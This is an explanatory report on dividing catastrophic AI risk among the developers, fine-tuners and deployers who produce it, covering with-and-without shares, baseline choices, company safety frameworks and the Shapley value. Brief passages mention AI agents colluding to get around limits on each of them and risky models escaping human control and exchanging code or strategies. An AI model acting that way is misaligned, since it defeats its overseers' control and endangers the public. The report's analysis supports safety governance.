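# Dividing jointly produced catastrophic AI risk among the actors who produce it

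## What it means to divide a jointly produced risk

Risk attribution means dividing a risk that several parties create together among those parties. Investment firms do this when they calculate how much of their risk capital, the money they hold against losses, each trading desk uses. After the 2008 financial crisis, economists did the same for banks, since one bank's collapse can cause others to fail. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence (AI). Several companies are building systems that many researchers fear could contribute to a catastrophe, and a single system often passes through several companies before a customer uses it. The resulting risk may not come from any one company alone.

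Definitions of "catastrophe" vary widely. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the term for several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. California and New York set the bar much lower in their recent AI laws, at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over a billion dollars of damage, according to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Either definition works for dividing a risk, as long as it is the same for every actor and covers the same period, because a yearly probability can't be added to a ten-year one.

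### Who the actors are

Actors can contribute to a risk in parallel. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each train their own models, and each model could fail by itself or help somebody who wants to do harm. Actors can also contribute in sequence. A base-model provider trains a large general-purpose model, a fine-tuner trains it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and a deployer builds the result into a product and decides who may use it, for what, and with which safeguards. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, 2025) describes such AI supply chains as networks of outsourced models, data and tooling, and finds that they lack the modularity that lets other industries isolate a failure and correct it.

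The European Union's AI Act has roughly the same roles, with separate categories for providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). One company can hold more than one of these roles, and *Whose Risks Count* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has coding rules for such cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that the most capable general-purpose systems ("frontier" AI) blur the roles further, because so many firms reuse and fine-tune one another's models.

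Dividing a risk requires first listing the actors who produce it, and that list is partly a matter of choice. A company that trains a base model and also sells the finished product could count as one actor or two. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) also includes the user who types the request. The examples below leave users out and treat their conduct as part of the background conditions.

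### Why anyone would want shares

The most practical reason to divide a jointly produced risk is that a government may limit the total risk it will tolerate from an industry but can only give orders to companies, so it has to turn that total into a limit for each one. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) describes the same difficulty in banking, where supervisors have to set their tools for the financial system as a whole and then apply them to individual banks.

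AI developers have run into a similar problem. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic argues that the overall level of risk depends on many developers and that society should care about the risk of the whole ecosystem. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and doesn't quantify anyone's share of the risk. The numerical risk budgets that AI researchers propose tend to divide risk within a single organisation. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), one developer divides its budget among the capabilities it is working on. In *CENTRY* (2026), the budget for one AI system is the sum of three limits, one each for its datasets, hardware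 and models.

If the total risk isn't divided, a company can measure itself against its competitors. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI takes other developers' conduct into account through marginal risk, the difference a model makes relative to some chosen comparison. If ten companies in turn each release a model slightly riskier than the last, each can truthfully report a small addition while the total keeps rising. Ziosi and colleagues discuss this under the name "boiling frog." Requiring shares to sum to the total ensures that the whole increase is accounted for, because any risk left out of one actor's share must be included in another's.

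Shares can also guide where precautions are placed. If most of a system's risk arises when a fine-tuner strips out safeguards, a rule that binds only the base-model provider won't address it. But contribution to the risk is only one of four factors that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would weigh in allocating responsibility along a supply chain, along with what each actor knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. At present, allocations often have to rely on expert judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts assigned primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and comparatively little to the firms that supply computing infrastructure. Such a ranking is useful, but it doesn't show whether developers account for half of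 the risk or nine tenths.

Hilbert lists the division of responsibility among several actors as the first of four gaps in how American law handles harm from AI. If one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, a victim will struggle to prove how much each contributed. Estimating each company's share of the risk would help with that, but this differs from its share of the blame, because a company can add a great deal of risk without being at fault.

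### Total risk, group risk and adding up

Total risk is the risk when all the actors do what they are doing, expressed as a probability of catastrophe or a measure of loss. Dividing it also requires knowing group risks. A group risk is the risk that would exist if only some of the actors were active. It is usually written v(S), where S is the set of active actors, so v(A, B) is the risk from A and B with everyone else absent. The group risk of a single actor is called its stand-alone risk.

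When nobody is active, v is zero, so it counts only the risk that the actors add to a baseline, the state of the world without them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that for many AI risks it is unclear whether that baseline should include the AI systems already in use, and if so, whose.

Shares add up when they sum exactly to the total risk. In general, they don't if each actor's share is its stand-alone risk. Tarashev and colleagues explain why with the example of trading desks. A firm's risk is lower than the sum of its desks' stand-alone risks when the desks' positions partly cancel out, and higher when losses at one desk set off losses at another.

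### Three cases

Three small examples show how risks can combine. The figures are invented, and they are large so that the differences are easy to see. Safety regulators usually work with much smaller numbers. For example, Koessler and colleagues cite an American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely.

In the **independent case**, developers A, B and C work in parallel, and whether one causes a catastrophe has no bearing on whether another does. Over some fixed period, A has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, B 20 percent and C 10 percent. The probability that none of them does is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, so the total risk is 49.6 percent, while the stand-alone risks sum to 60 percent.

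The other 10.4 points come from counting overlapping catastrophes more than once. In 1,000 copies of the world, A would cause a catastrophe in 300, B in 200 and C in 100. In 92 of these worlds exactly two of the developers each cause one, and in 6 all three do. Adding 300, 200 and 100 gives 600, which counts the 92 worlds twice and the 6 worlds three times. A catastrophe happens in only 496 worlds, so the sum is 104 worlds too high, or 10.4 points.

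For small independent risks, the overlap is almost zero. If each developer's chance were a thousand times smaller, the sum would be 0.06 percent, which exceeds the total by about a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Adding the risks is therefore often accurate enough for regulators. Koessler and colleagues report that American rules for rocket launches once set a separate ceiling of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced these with a single ceiling of 100 in a million for all three together.

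How the risk divides also depends on how it is measured. If the measure is average harm, and a second catastrophe would do as much damage as the first, the three developers' risks can be added without correcting for overlap. Anterola and colleagues measure cyberattack risk this way, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then summing over the routes of attack. If the first disaster would destroy almost everything, a second would add little harm, so the probability of at least one is the more sensible measure.

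The assumption that AI systems fail independently is a strong one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents (AI systems that act with some autonomy) may fail together if they were trained similarly. Companies that use similar methods and data may well ship similar flaws.

In the **interchangeable case**, this overlap is complete. Developers X and Y each release a model, and the danger comes from someone who needs one such model and does not care which. The risk is 10 percent with only X's model on the market, 10 percent with only Y's, and 10 percent with both. If the two risks were independent, the total would be 19 percent. This situation is called redundancy. One actor's contribution can replace another's, so removing either one alone changes little.

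In the **supply-chain case**, by contrast, the actors create more risk together than the sum of what each creates alone, which is called complementarity. The base model alone creates a risk of 1 percent. Adding only the fine-tuner raises the risk to 5 percent, adding only the deployer raises it to 2 percent, and adding both raises it to 12 percent. Without the base model, the fine-tuner and deployer have nothing to work on and create no risk. The stand-alone risks therefore sum to 1 percent, a twelfth of the total.

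Complementarity also arises when AI agents interact. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes dangers that exist only when agents operate together, such as collusion to get around limits that apply to each of them. Small faults that people could tolerate in one agent may also compound across many. Chin mentions harms from interaction that nobody can trace to a single agent. Unlike the overlap between independent risks, redundancy and complementarity do not fade as the risks get smaller. If every figure in the supply-chain case were divided by a thousand, the total would still be twelve times the sum of the stand-alone risks.

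| Case | One actor active | Two actors active | All actors active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | A 30%; B 20%; C 10% | A and B 44%; A and C 37%; B and C 28% | 49.6% |
| Interchangeable | X 10%; Y 10% | X and Y 10% | 10% |
| Supply chain | base-model provider 1%; fine-tuner 0%; deployer 0% | provider and fine-tuner 5%; provider and deployer 2%; fine-tuner and deployer 0% | 12% |

### Where the group risks would come from

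Only the last figure in each row describes the real world. The others describe worlds in which some company never trained or never released its model, and nobody can observe those. If the catastrophe has not happened, nobody can observe its frequency in the real world either. The figures therefore have to come from a risk model that gives one for every possible group of actors. Three actors form seven groups, ten form 1,023, and twenty form more than a million.

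Risk modellers have standard ways of combining probabilities. When any one of several routes is enough, they combine the chances as for A, B and C. Anterola and colleagues do this for a hacker who can get into a network either by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw. When every step of an attack has to succeed, modellers multiply the chances of each step succeeding given that all the earlier ones did. Hilbert objects to multiplying probabilities along the AI supply chain because each layer shapes the ones after it. This is a sound objection to multiplying the layers' separate probabilities, but not to multiplying conditional ones. Conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, though, because the modeller has to know, for instance, how often a deployer's safeguards fail on a model that a particular fine-tuner has altered. Anterola and colleagues offer their own inputs only as illustrations,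 and Ziosi and colleagues regard risk modelling for frontier AI as still nascent, with thin historical data and trouble capturing how risks depend on one another.

A modeller also has to decide what the remaining actors do when one is missing. The simplest choice is to hold their behaviour fixed, as the three cases do. Anthropic's argument for changing its policy assumes that their behaviour would change. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. If that is right, the group risk without the careful developer could be higher than the total risk with it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but that does not make it wrong, and anyone who fills in a table of group risks for real companies has to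 take a position on it.

Even a correctly filled-in table would not settle how to divide the risk. In the independent case, more than one developer's model causes the catastrophe in 98 of the 1,000 worlds, and the table does not show how to divide those worlds between them. X can point out that Y's model would have done the same damage, and Y can say the same about X's. In the supply chain, 11 of the 12 points appear only when actors work together. There are three ways to define one actor's part. Comparing the risk with and without the actor shows how far the total would fall if that actor alone dropped out. The Shapley value is the average amount the actor adds over every order in which the actors might have joined. Euler allocation starts from how fast the total rises as the actor gets slightly bigger, which is useful when the actors are already in place and the question is whether one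 of them should grow.

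## Risk with and without one actor

The simplest way to measure one actor's part in a joint risk is the with-and-without share, also called counterfactual marginal attribution. It is the total risk minus the risk that would remain if that actor were absent and everyone else carried on as before. If N is the full set of actors and v gives the risk that a set of actors produces, actor A's share is v(N) − v(N without A). Finance applies the same calculation to the parts of a portfolio, and *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) calls the result the marginal risk contribution.

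For twenty actors, a full table of the risk from every possible group has more than a million entries, but calculating the with-and-without shares requires only 21 of them, the total risk and the risk with each actor absent in turn.

### The three cases

In the independent case, the total risk is 49.6 percent. If A shut down, B and C would still create a risk of 28 percent, so A's share is 21.6 percentage points. The same subtraction gives B 12.6 points (49.6 − 37) and C 5.6 points (49.6 − 44). The three shares sum to 39.8 points, which leaves 9.8 points unassigned.

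The missing points come from the worlds in which more than one developer causes a catastrophe. Removing A prevents a catastrophe only where A would have been the sole cause, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 21.6 percent. The probability is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 12.6 percent, for B and 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 5.6 percent, for C. These are the with-and-without shares, so their sum is the probability that exactly one developer causes a catastrophe. In the 98 worlds out of 1,000 where two or three developers do, removing any one of them would not prevent a catastrophe, so the method assigns the risk from those worlds to no one.

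This gap, like the overlap between stand-alone risks, almost disappears when the risks are small, but the gap caused by redundancy remains. In the interchangeable case, removing either X or Y leaves attackers with the other's model and a risk of 10 percent. Both shares are therefore zero, although X and Y together create the whole 10 points. If X releases its model first, its share is 10 points until Y's model arrives, then drops to zero, even though X has changed nothing and the total risk is the same.

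In the supply-chain case, the shares add up to more than the total risk of 12 percent. Nothing dangerous happens without the base model, so its provider's share is the full 12 percentage points. Without the fine-tuner, the provider and deployer create a risk of 2 percent, so the fine-tuner's share is 10 points. Without the deployer, a risk of 5 percent remains, so the deployer's share is 7 points. The three shares sum to 29 points.

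The extra 17 points come from counting jointly produced risk more than once. The base model alone creates 1 point of risk. The fine-tuner's changes to it add 4 points, the deployer's product adds 1, and the last 6 appear only when all three companies take part. The method counts the base model's own point once, in the provider's share. It counts the 4 points and the 1 point twice each, because removing either of the two companies involved eliminates them, and it counts the 6 points three times. The total is 1 + 8 + 2 + 18 = 29.

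So the shares tend to sum to too little when actors can replace one another and too much when they depend on one another. Tasche proves that the sum can't exceed the total for a family of risk measures common in finance, in which pooling positions never creates extra risk and doubling every position doubles the risk. Under the same conditions, each share is also no larger than the matching Euler share. An AI supply chain violates the pooling condition. A whole industry probably contains both replaceable and interdependent actors, so the two errors could cancel, and a sum that matched the total would not show that the individual shares were sensible.

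### Forcing the shares to add up

If the shares don't add up to the total risk, an obvious fix is to divide each share by the sum of the shares and multiply by the total risk. Tasche describes this as a work-around that people in finance sometimes use.

| Case | Total risk | With-and-without shares | Sum | Rescaled shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49.6 | A 21.6; B 12.6; C 5.6 | 39.8 | A 26.9; B 15.7; C 7.0 |
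| Interchangeable | 10 | X 0; Y 0 | 0 | none (zero divided by zero) |
| Supply chain | 12 | provider 12; fine-tuner 10; deployer 7 | 29 | provider 5.0; fine-tuner 4.1; deployer 2.9 |

Rescaling fails in the interchangeable case because two zeros multiplied by any number still sum to zero, not 10. Where it does work, the rescaled figures no longer match how much the risk would fall if an actor left the market. A's rescaled figure is 26.9 points, but the risk would fall by 21.6 points if A left.

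Tasche wants shares of risk that a bank can safely compare with profits. If a position earns more per unit of its risk share than the portfolio earns per unit of total risk, enlarging that position slightly should improve the portfolio's ratio of profit to risk. Rescaled shares don't guarantee this in general. Tasche shows that, when the risk measure is smooth, only Euler shares guarantee it whatever the expected profits are. A regulator who used rescaled shares to decide which AI companies were worth their risk could likewise favour the growth of the wrong company.

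Rescaling can also assign one actor the harm that other actors create redundantly. Suppose X and Y are interchangeable and together create 10 units of average harm, while a third developer, Z, creates 1 unit by an unrelated route. The with-and-without shares are 0 for X, 0 for Y and 1 for Z. Rescaling them to sum to the total of 11 units multiplies each by 11, so Z is assigned all 11 units and X and Y are assigned none.

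### What one decision changes

The unscaled with-and-without share is useful to a company deciding whether to stay in the market, or a regulator deciding whether to stop that company, because it measures how much the risk would change as a result. In the supply chain, stopping the deployer removes 7 points, stopping the fine-tuner removes 10 and stopping the provider removes 12. A regulator with the power to stop one company is choosing among these figures and has no reason to add them, so it doesn't matter that they sum to 29.

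These shares mislead when somebody adds them, or when several actors make the same decision at once. Stopping both the fine-tuner and the deployer leaves the base model's 1 point, so it removes 11 points, although their separate shares add up to 17. Stopping both X and Y removes 10 points, although their separate shares add up to zero. Redoing the subtraction for the whole group that would act together corrects this. But if X and Y decide separately, neither has a reason to do so. Each can truthfully claim that its own departure would not reduce the risk, and both stay.

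The shares can look small even when the actors are not perfectly interchangeable. Suppose three developers are racing to build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. Each has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, and the first to succeed determines what happens to everyone. The first system has a 90 percent chance of being catastrophically unsafe, whoever builds it.

With three developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent, and the risk of catastrophe is nine tenths of that, or 89.28 percent. With two developers, the risk is 86.4 percent. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 points, and could describe its entry as a minor change to an already terrible situation. But the three are identical, so each has a share of 2.88 points, and together these shares account for only 8.64 of the 89.28 points. Most of the risk came from going from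 no developers to one, which added 72 points, while the second developer added 14.4.

Koessler and colleagues argue that added risk should be reported in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. An increase of 2.88 points on 86.4 is a relative rise of about 3 percent, but in absolute terms the third developer adds nearly 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which no other industry would be allowed to call small. This figure assumes that the other two developers behave as they would have anyway. If a third competitor makes them hurry, or makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach, its entry adds more risk.

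### Choosing the baseline

AI companies rarely estimate what would happen if they did not exist. They usually assess the marginal risk of a particular model, and the result depends heavily on which baseline they pick.

One possible baseline is a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates every step of an attack by people without a language model, using historical frequencies, case studies, incident reports and expert reviewers, and then estimates what language models add. This suits cyberattacks and biological weapons, which predate AI. According to the paper, the method applies differently to loss-of-control scenarios because they have no such baseline. Koessler and colleagues make a similar distinction, and prefer thresholds based on marginal risk only for dangers that AI makes worse.

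A company can also fix the baseline at a past date, commonly 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, discusses fixed baselines in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It credits them with consistency but objects that they could handicap a company whose rivals take less care, and that they ignore changes in the threat unrelated to AI. The other options are moving baselines, where a company compares its new model with its own previous one or with whatever its competitors have already released.

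The choice of baseline matters most over a series of releases. Suppose that a certain kind of attack has a 2 percent chance of happening without AI, and that ten successive models each add 0.4 percentage points, bringing the chance to 6 percent. Suppose also that every company has promised not to release a model that adds more than 1 point. If the baseline is a world without AI, releasing the third model breaks the promise, because the risk is then 1.2 points above the baseline. If each company instead compares its model with the latest one on the market, all ten releases keep the promise. Under this second baseline, a company could also add 1.6 points by releasing two models that add 0.8 points each.

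Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, make this argument about real companies. They distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They review AI developers' safety policies and find that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. They worry that a shift toward post-AI baselines lets each model look safe on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They ask developers to specify their baseline, to be more open about what drives the risk, and to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes too high.

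The arithmetic behind this is hard to dispute, but it depends on each new model adding risk. If a new model only replaces an old one, as Y's replaces X's, the total risk doesn't change. So the argument is strongest for a steady run of small, real increases, which could come from more capable models or from more people using them.

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that a developer not justify one open release by comparing it with its previous open release. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so every open release permanently raises the baseline for the next one.

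Unlike with-and-without shares, increments measured from a moving baseline add up to the total increase, so ten increases of 0.4 points make 4 points. But the companies in the example set no limit on that total. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in real companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They argue that an explicit tolerance would make any weakening of standards visible, because outsiders could compare it with a fixed limit.

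### Competitors' models in company frameworks

Comparing a new model with competitors' models has the most direct effect on safety, because a company can use the comparison to justify weakening its own precautions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, examines the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks, those of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, state or imply this reasoning.

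| Company | How the framework dealt with other developers' models, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, remain more protective than that developer, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. |
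| Google DeepMind | Might adjust recommended security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | Counted a model as critical only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | Considered how much a model added to available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | Considered how much a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

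The clauses differ considerably in strength. Amazon's only example of an existing tool was internet search, so including its clause in the list takes some interpretation. Meta's definition is almost a pure with-and-without test. In the interchangeable case, neither X's model nor Y's would count as critical under that definition, because the attack would go ahead if either one alone were unavailable. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

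Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for their clauses, and both argued that safeguards can be redundant. If a competitor has already released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, strong safeguards on a similar model do little to reduce total risk, and they take time and money. To act on this reasoning, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would leave total risk about the same.

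Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had passed a threshold, even though it had far better access to that model than to anyone else's. Competitive pressure encourages a company to overestimate a rival's model or underestimate the rival's safeguards, and either error will lead it to relax its own precautions by mistake.

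Even with perfect information, the total stays put only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist looking for help with a biological weapon, Williams and colleagues list three:

- **Awareness.** People who want to misuse a model have to know about the competitor's risky one. They may not, and may turn to a better-known model instead.
- **Low switching costs.** They have to be able to change to the competitor's model easily. Running an open-weight model, for instance, can take more skill and hardware than using a chatbot.
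- **No complementarities.** Having two risky models must be no more useful to them than having one. Models with different strengths could do more harm in combination.

They rate awareness and low switching costs as questionable and the absence of complementarities as unlikely. Together these conditions describe the interchangeable case, and small departures from it matter. Suppose the risk is 10 percent when everyone who wants an unguarded model can get one. X has released such a model, but a fifth of these people have never heard of it or can't get it to work, so the risk is about 8 percent. If Y now drops its safeguards and those people use Y's model, the risk returns to 10 percent. Y has added 2 points, though it believed its decision would add nothing. If attackers also gain from combining the two models, the risk rises above 10 percent.

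The redundancy argument fits accidents poorly. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users, so a second careless chatbot harms more people. Loss of control looks more like the independent case. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, two could double that chance. Escaped models might also exchange code or strategies, which would add complementarity.

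If every company may match the least careful one, a single defector can also quickly lower standards across the industry. Williams and colleagues warn of a slower "boiling frog" decline as well, through many small reductions in safeguards. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the developer it is responding to slows this decline but doesn't prevent it, since standards can still fall a long way even if every company keeps such a promise. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about several of the twelve companies they scored. Williams and colleagues add that some courts might not accept other companies' conduct as an excuse, and compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at several mines.

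### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Companies revise these frameworks often, and the clauses in the table were in force in October 2025. Google had softened its clause the month before by dropping a line that made its adoption of the framework's protocols depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic has since made the largest change, replacing its policy in February 2026 and amending the new one four times by July.

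In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models below acceptable levels, and the clause about lowering safeguards was an exception to that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes neither the promise nor the clause.

Anthropic can still decide to proceed partly because its own systems add relatively little risk, even if it concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison with them affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Ordinarily the chief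 executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is limited. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* presents assessing both overall and marginal risk as a way for the company to signal that it considers the industry's risk too high. This improves on reporting marginal risk alone and partly meets Chen and Alaga's request for openness. But an acknowledgement doesn't lower the risk, and the policy no longer contains an absolute risk level at which Anthropic would stop regardless of what its rivals did.

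In its new policy, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. Every company can regard the others' risk as unavoidable. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that counting competitors' expected systems in the baseline could lead each company to act recklessly because it expects the others to.

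Other parts of the policy work against this. Anthropic still judges whether a model gives dangerous help with novel chemical or biological weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so competitors' releases can't make that threshold harder to cross. Some commitments also become stricter as rivals improve. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their efforts, and delay its own models until it does. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses the lead.

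In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. In the terms used here, he thinks Anthropic's with-and-without share can be negative, because other companies adopt published safety techniques and copy practices that help Anthropic recruit staff and win customers.

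No share can be negative in the three cases above, because every other actor's behaviour is fixed and an extra actor can only add danger. A share can be negative when rivals respond to an actor's presence. Suppose the rivals would create 20 units of average harm by themselves, and Anthropic's example reduces this to 12 while its own models add 5. The total is 17, so Anthropic's share is −3. If its presence instead speeds up the race and raises the rivals' harm to 24, the total is 29 and its share is +9. Amodei concedes a real tension between the greater influence over safety that a company gains by leading the field and the acceleration this causes for everyone. He considers Anthropic's record a vindication of the strategy, but the sign of Anthropic's share depends on what the rivals would have done without it, and he offers no estimate of that.

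In November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve future ones. A with-and-without calculation again gives Anthropic little credit for either step if it holds rivals' behaviour fixed and their models can do the same damage. Most of the benefit would then have to come from other companies taking the same steps.

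## The Shapley value: averaging over every order of arrival

The with-and-without share measures only what each actor adds when all the others are already present, so X and Y, the interchangeable developers, each got zero.

The Shapley value instead averages the risk each actor adds over every order in which the actors could enter the market. In each order, the actors enter one at a time, and an actor's contribution is the amount the risk rises when it enters. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 to divide the earnings of players who cooperate. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random." Replacing earnings with risk and coalitions with groups of actors leaves the arithmetic the same but reverses some of the incentives.

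### The supply chain in six orders

Three actors can arrive in six orders. In the supply-chain case, the base model alone creates a 1 percent risk. Adding only the fine-tuner raises it to 5 percent, adding only the deployer raises it to 2 percent, and adding both raises it to 12 percent.

| Order of entry | Provider adds | Fine-tuner adds | Deployer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, fine-tuner, deployer | 1 | 4 | 7 |
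| Provider, deployer, fine-tuner | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Fine-tuner, provider, deployer | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Fine-tuner, deployer, provider | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer, provider, fine-tuner | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Deployer, fine-tuner, provider | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **4** | **2.5** |

The provider's share is 5.5 points, the fine-tuner's 4 and the deployer's 2.5. The risk rises from zero to 12 points in every order, so each row sums to 12, and so do the averages.

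The usual formula reaches the same result without listing the orders. For n actors, actor i's share is

share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of actors in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S enter before i, and the second is what i adds to S. With three actors, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single actor and 1/3 for the other two together. The provider's share is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/3 × 12 = 5.5.

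Four of the six orders could never happen, because nobody can fine-tune or deploy a model that doesn't exist. Counting only the two possible orders would give the provider 1 point, the fine-tuner 7 and the deployer 4. The provider might prefer this division, which takes the base model as given and assigns nearly all the risk to the provider's customers.

*Shapley values*, an essay about measuring the good that charities do, defends averaging over every order with the example of a government that builds vaccination clinics and a charity that reminds parents to use them. If credit depended on timing, whichever acted second could claim all the extra vaccinations, and a donor could increase its credit by waiting for others to give first. If blame for a risk depended on timing, a company would instead want to enter first in a supply chain, before the dangerous combinations exist, and last in a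 crowded market, where its model adds nothing new. Averaging over every order removes both incentives. The drawback is that the orders no longer describe what happened, so the 5.5 points do not forecast what any decision by the provider would change.

### Interchangeable actors

In the interchangeable case, whichever of X and Y enters first adds 10 points and the other adds none, so each has a share of 5 points.

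The essay compares this to the invention of calculus. A with-and-without calculation gives Newton and Leibniz no credit, because each would have invented it without the other. The Shapley value gives them half each. The essay's closest example to AI risk is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first released only in part. If ten people each replicate the model and publish it, and the first publication does all the damage, removing any one of them changes nothing, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the damage.

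The shares are less even when some actors are replaceable and others are not. Suppose a base model creates a 12 percent risk once at least one company has fine-tuned it, and none before that. With one fine-tuner, the provider and the fine-tuner have 6 points each. With nine interchangeable fine-tuners, the provider adds the full 12 points unless it enters first, which occurs in a tenth of the orders. Its share therefore rises to 10.8 points, although the total risk is still 12, and the nine fine-tuners have about 0.13 each. The same pattern appears in the essay's hiring example, where an employer with three equally good applicants for a post gets three quarters of the credit for the work.

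### The conditions that single it out

Averaging over orders may look like an arbitrary choice. The main argument for it is a theorem that Shapley proved in 1953. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, state it in its modern form, with four conditions that a rule for dividing a total should meet:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two actors that add the same amount to every group have equal shares.
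- An actor that never changes the risk of any group has a share of zero.
- If two tables of group risks are added together, each actor's share of the combined table is the sum of its shares of the two. This is called additivity.

The Shapley value meets all four, and no other rule does. Several familiar rules miss by only one.

| Rule | Provider, fine-tuner, deployer | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
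| Stand-alone risk | 1, 0, 0 | Adding up |
| With-and-without share | 12, 10, 7 | Adding up |
| Actual order of entry | 1, 4, 7 | Equal treatment |
| Equal division | 4, 4, 4 | Nothing for an actor who never changes the risk |
| Rescaled with-and-without share | 5.0, 4.1, 2.9 | Additivity |

The proof starts by breaking the total into the parts that each combination of actors creates. For the supply chain, these are the parts that the with-and-without shares counted repeatedly: 1 point for the base model, 4 for the provider and fine-tuner, 1 for the provider and deployer, and 6 for all three. If the 4 points were the only risk, the deployer would have no share, because it never changes them. The provider and fine-tuner would have 2 points each, because they are equally necessary and the shares must add up to 4. The same reasoning applies to every other part, and additivity allows the results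 to be summed. The provider has 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5 points, the fine-tuner 2 + 2 = 4 and the deployer 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Any table of group risks breaks down into such parts in exactly one way, so no other answer is possible.

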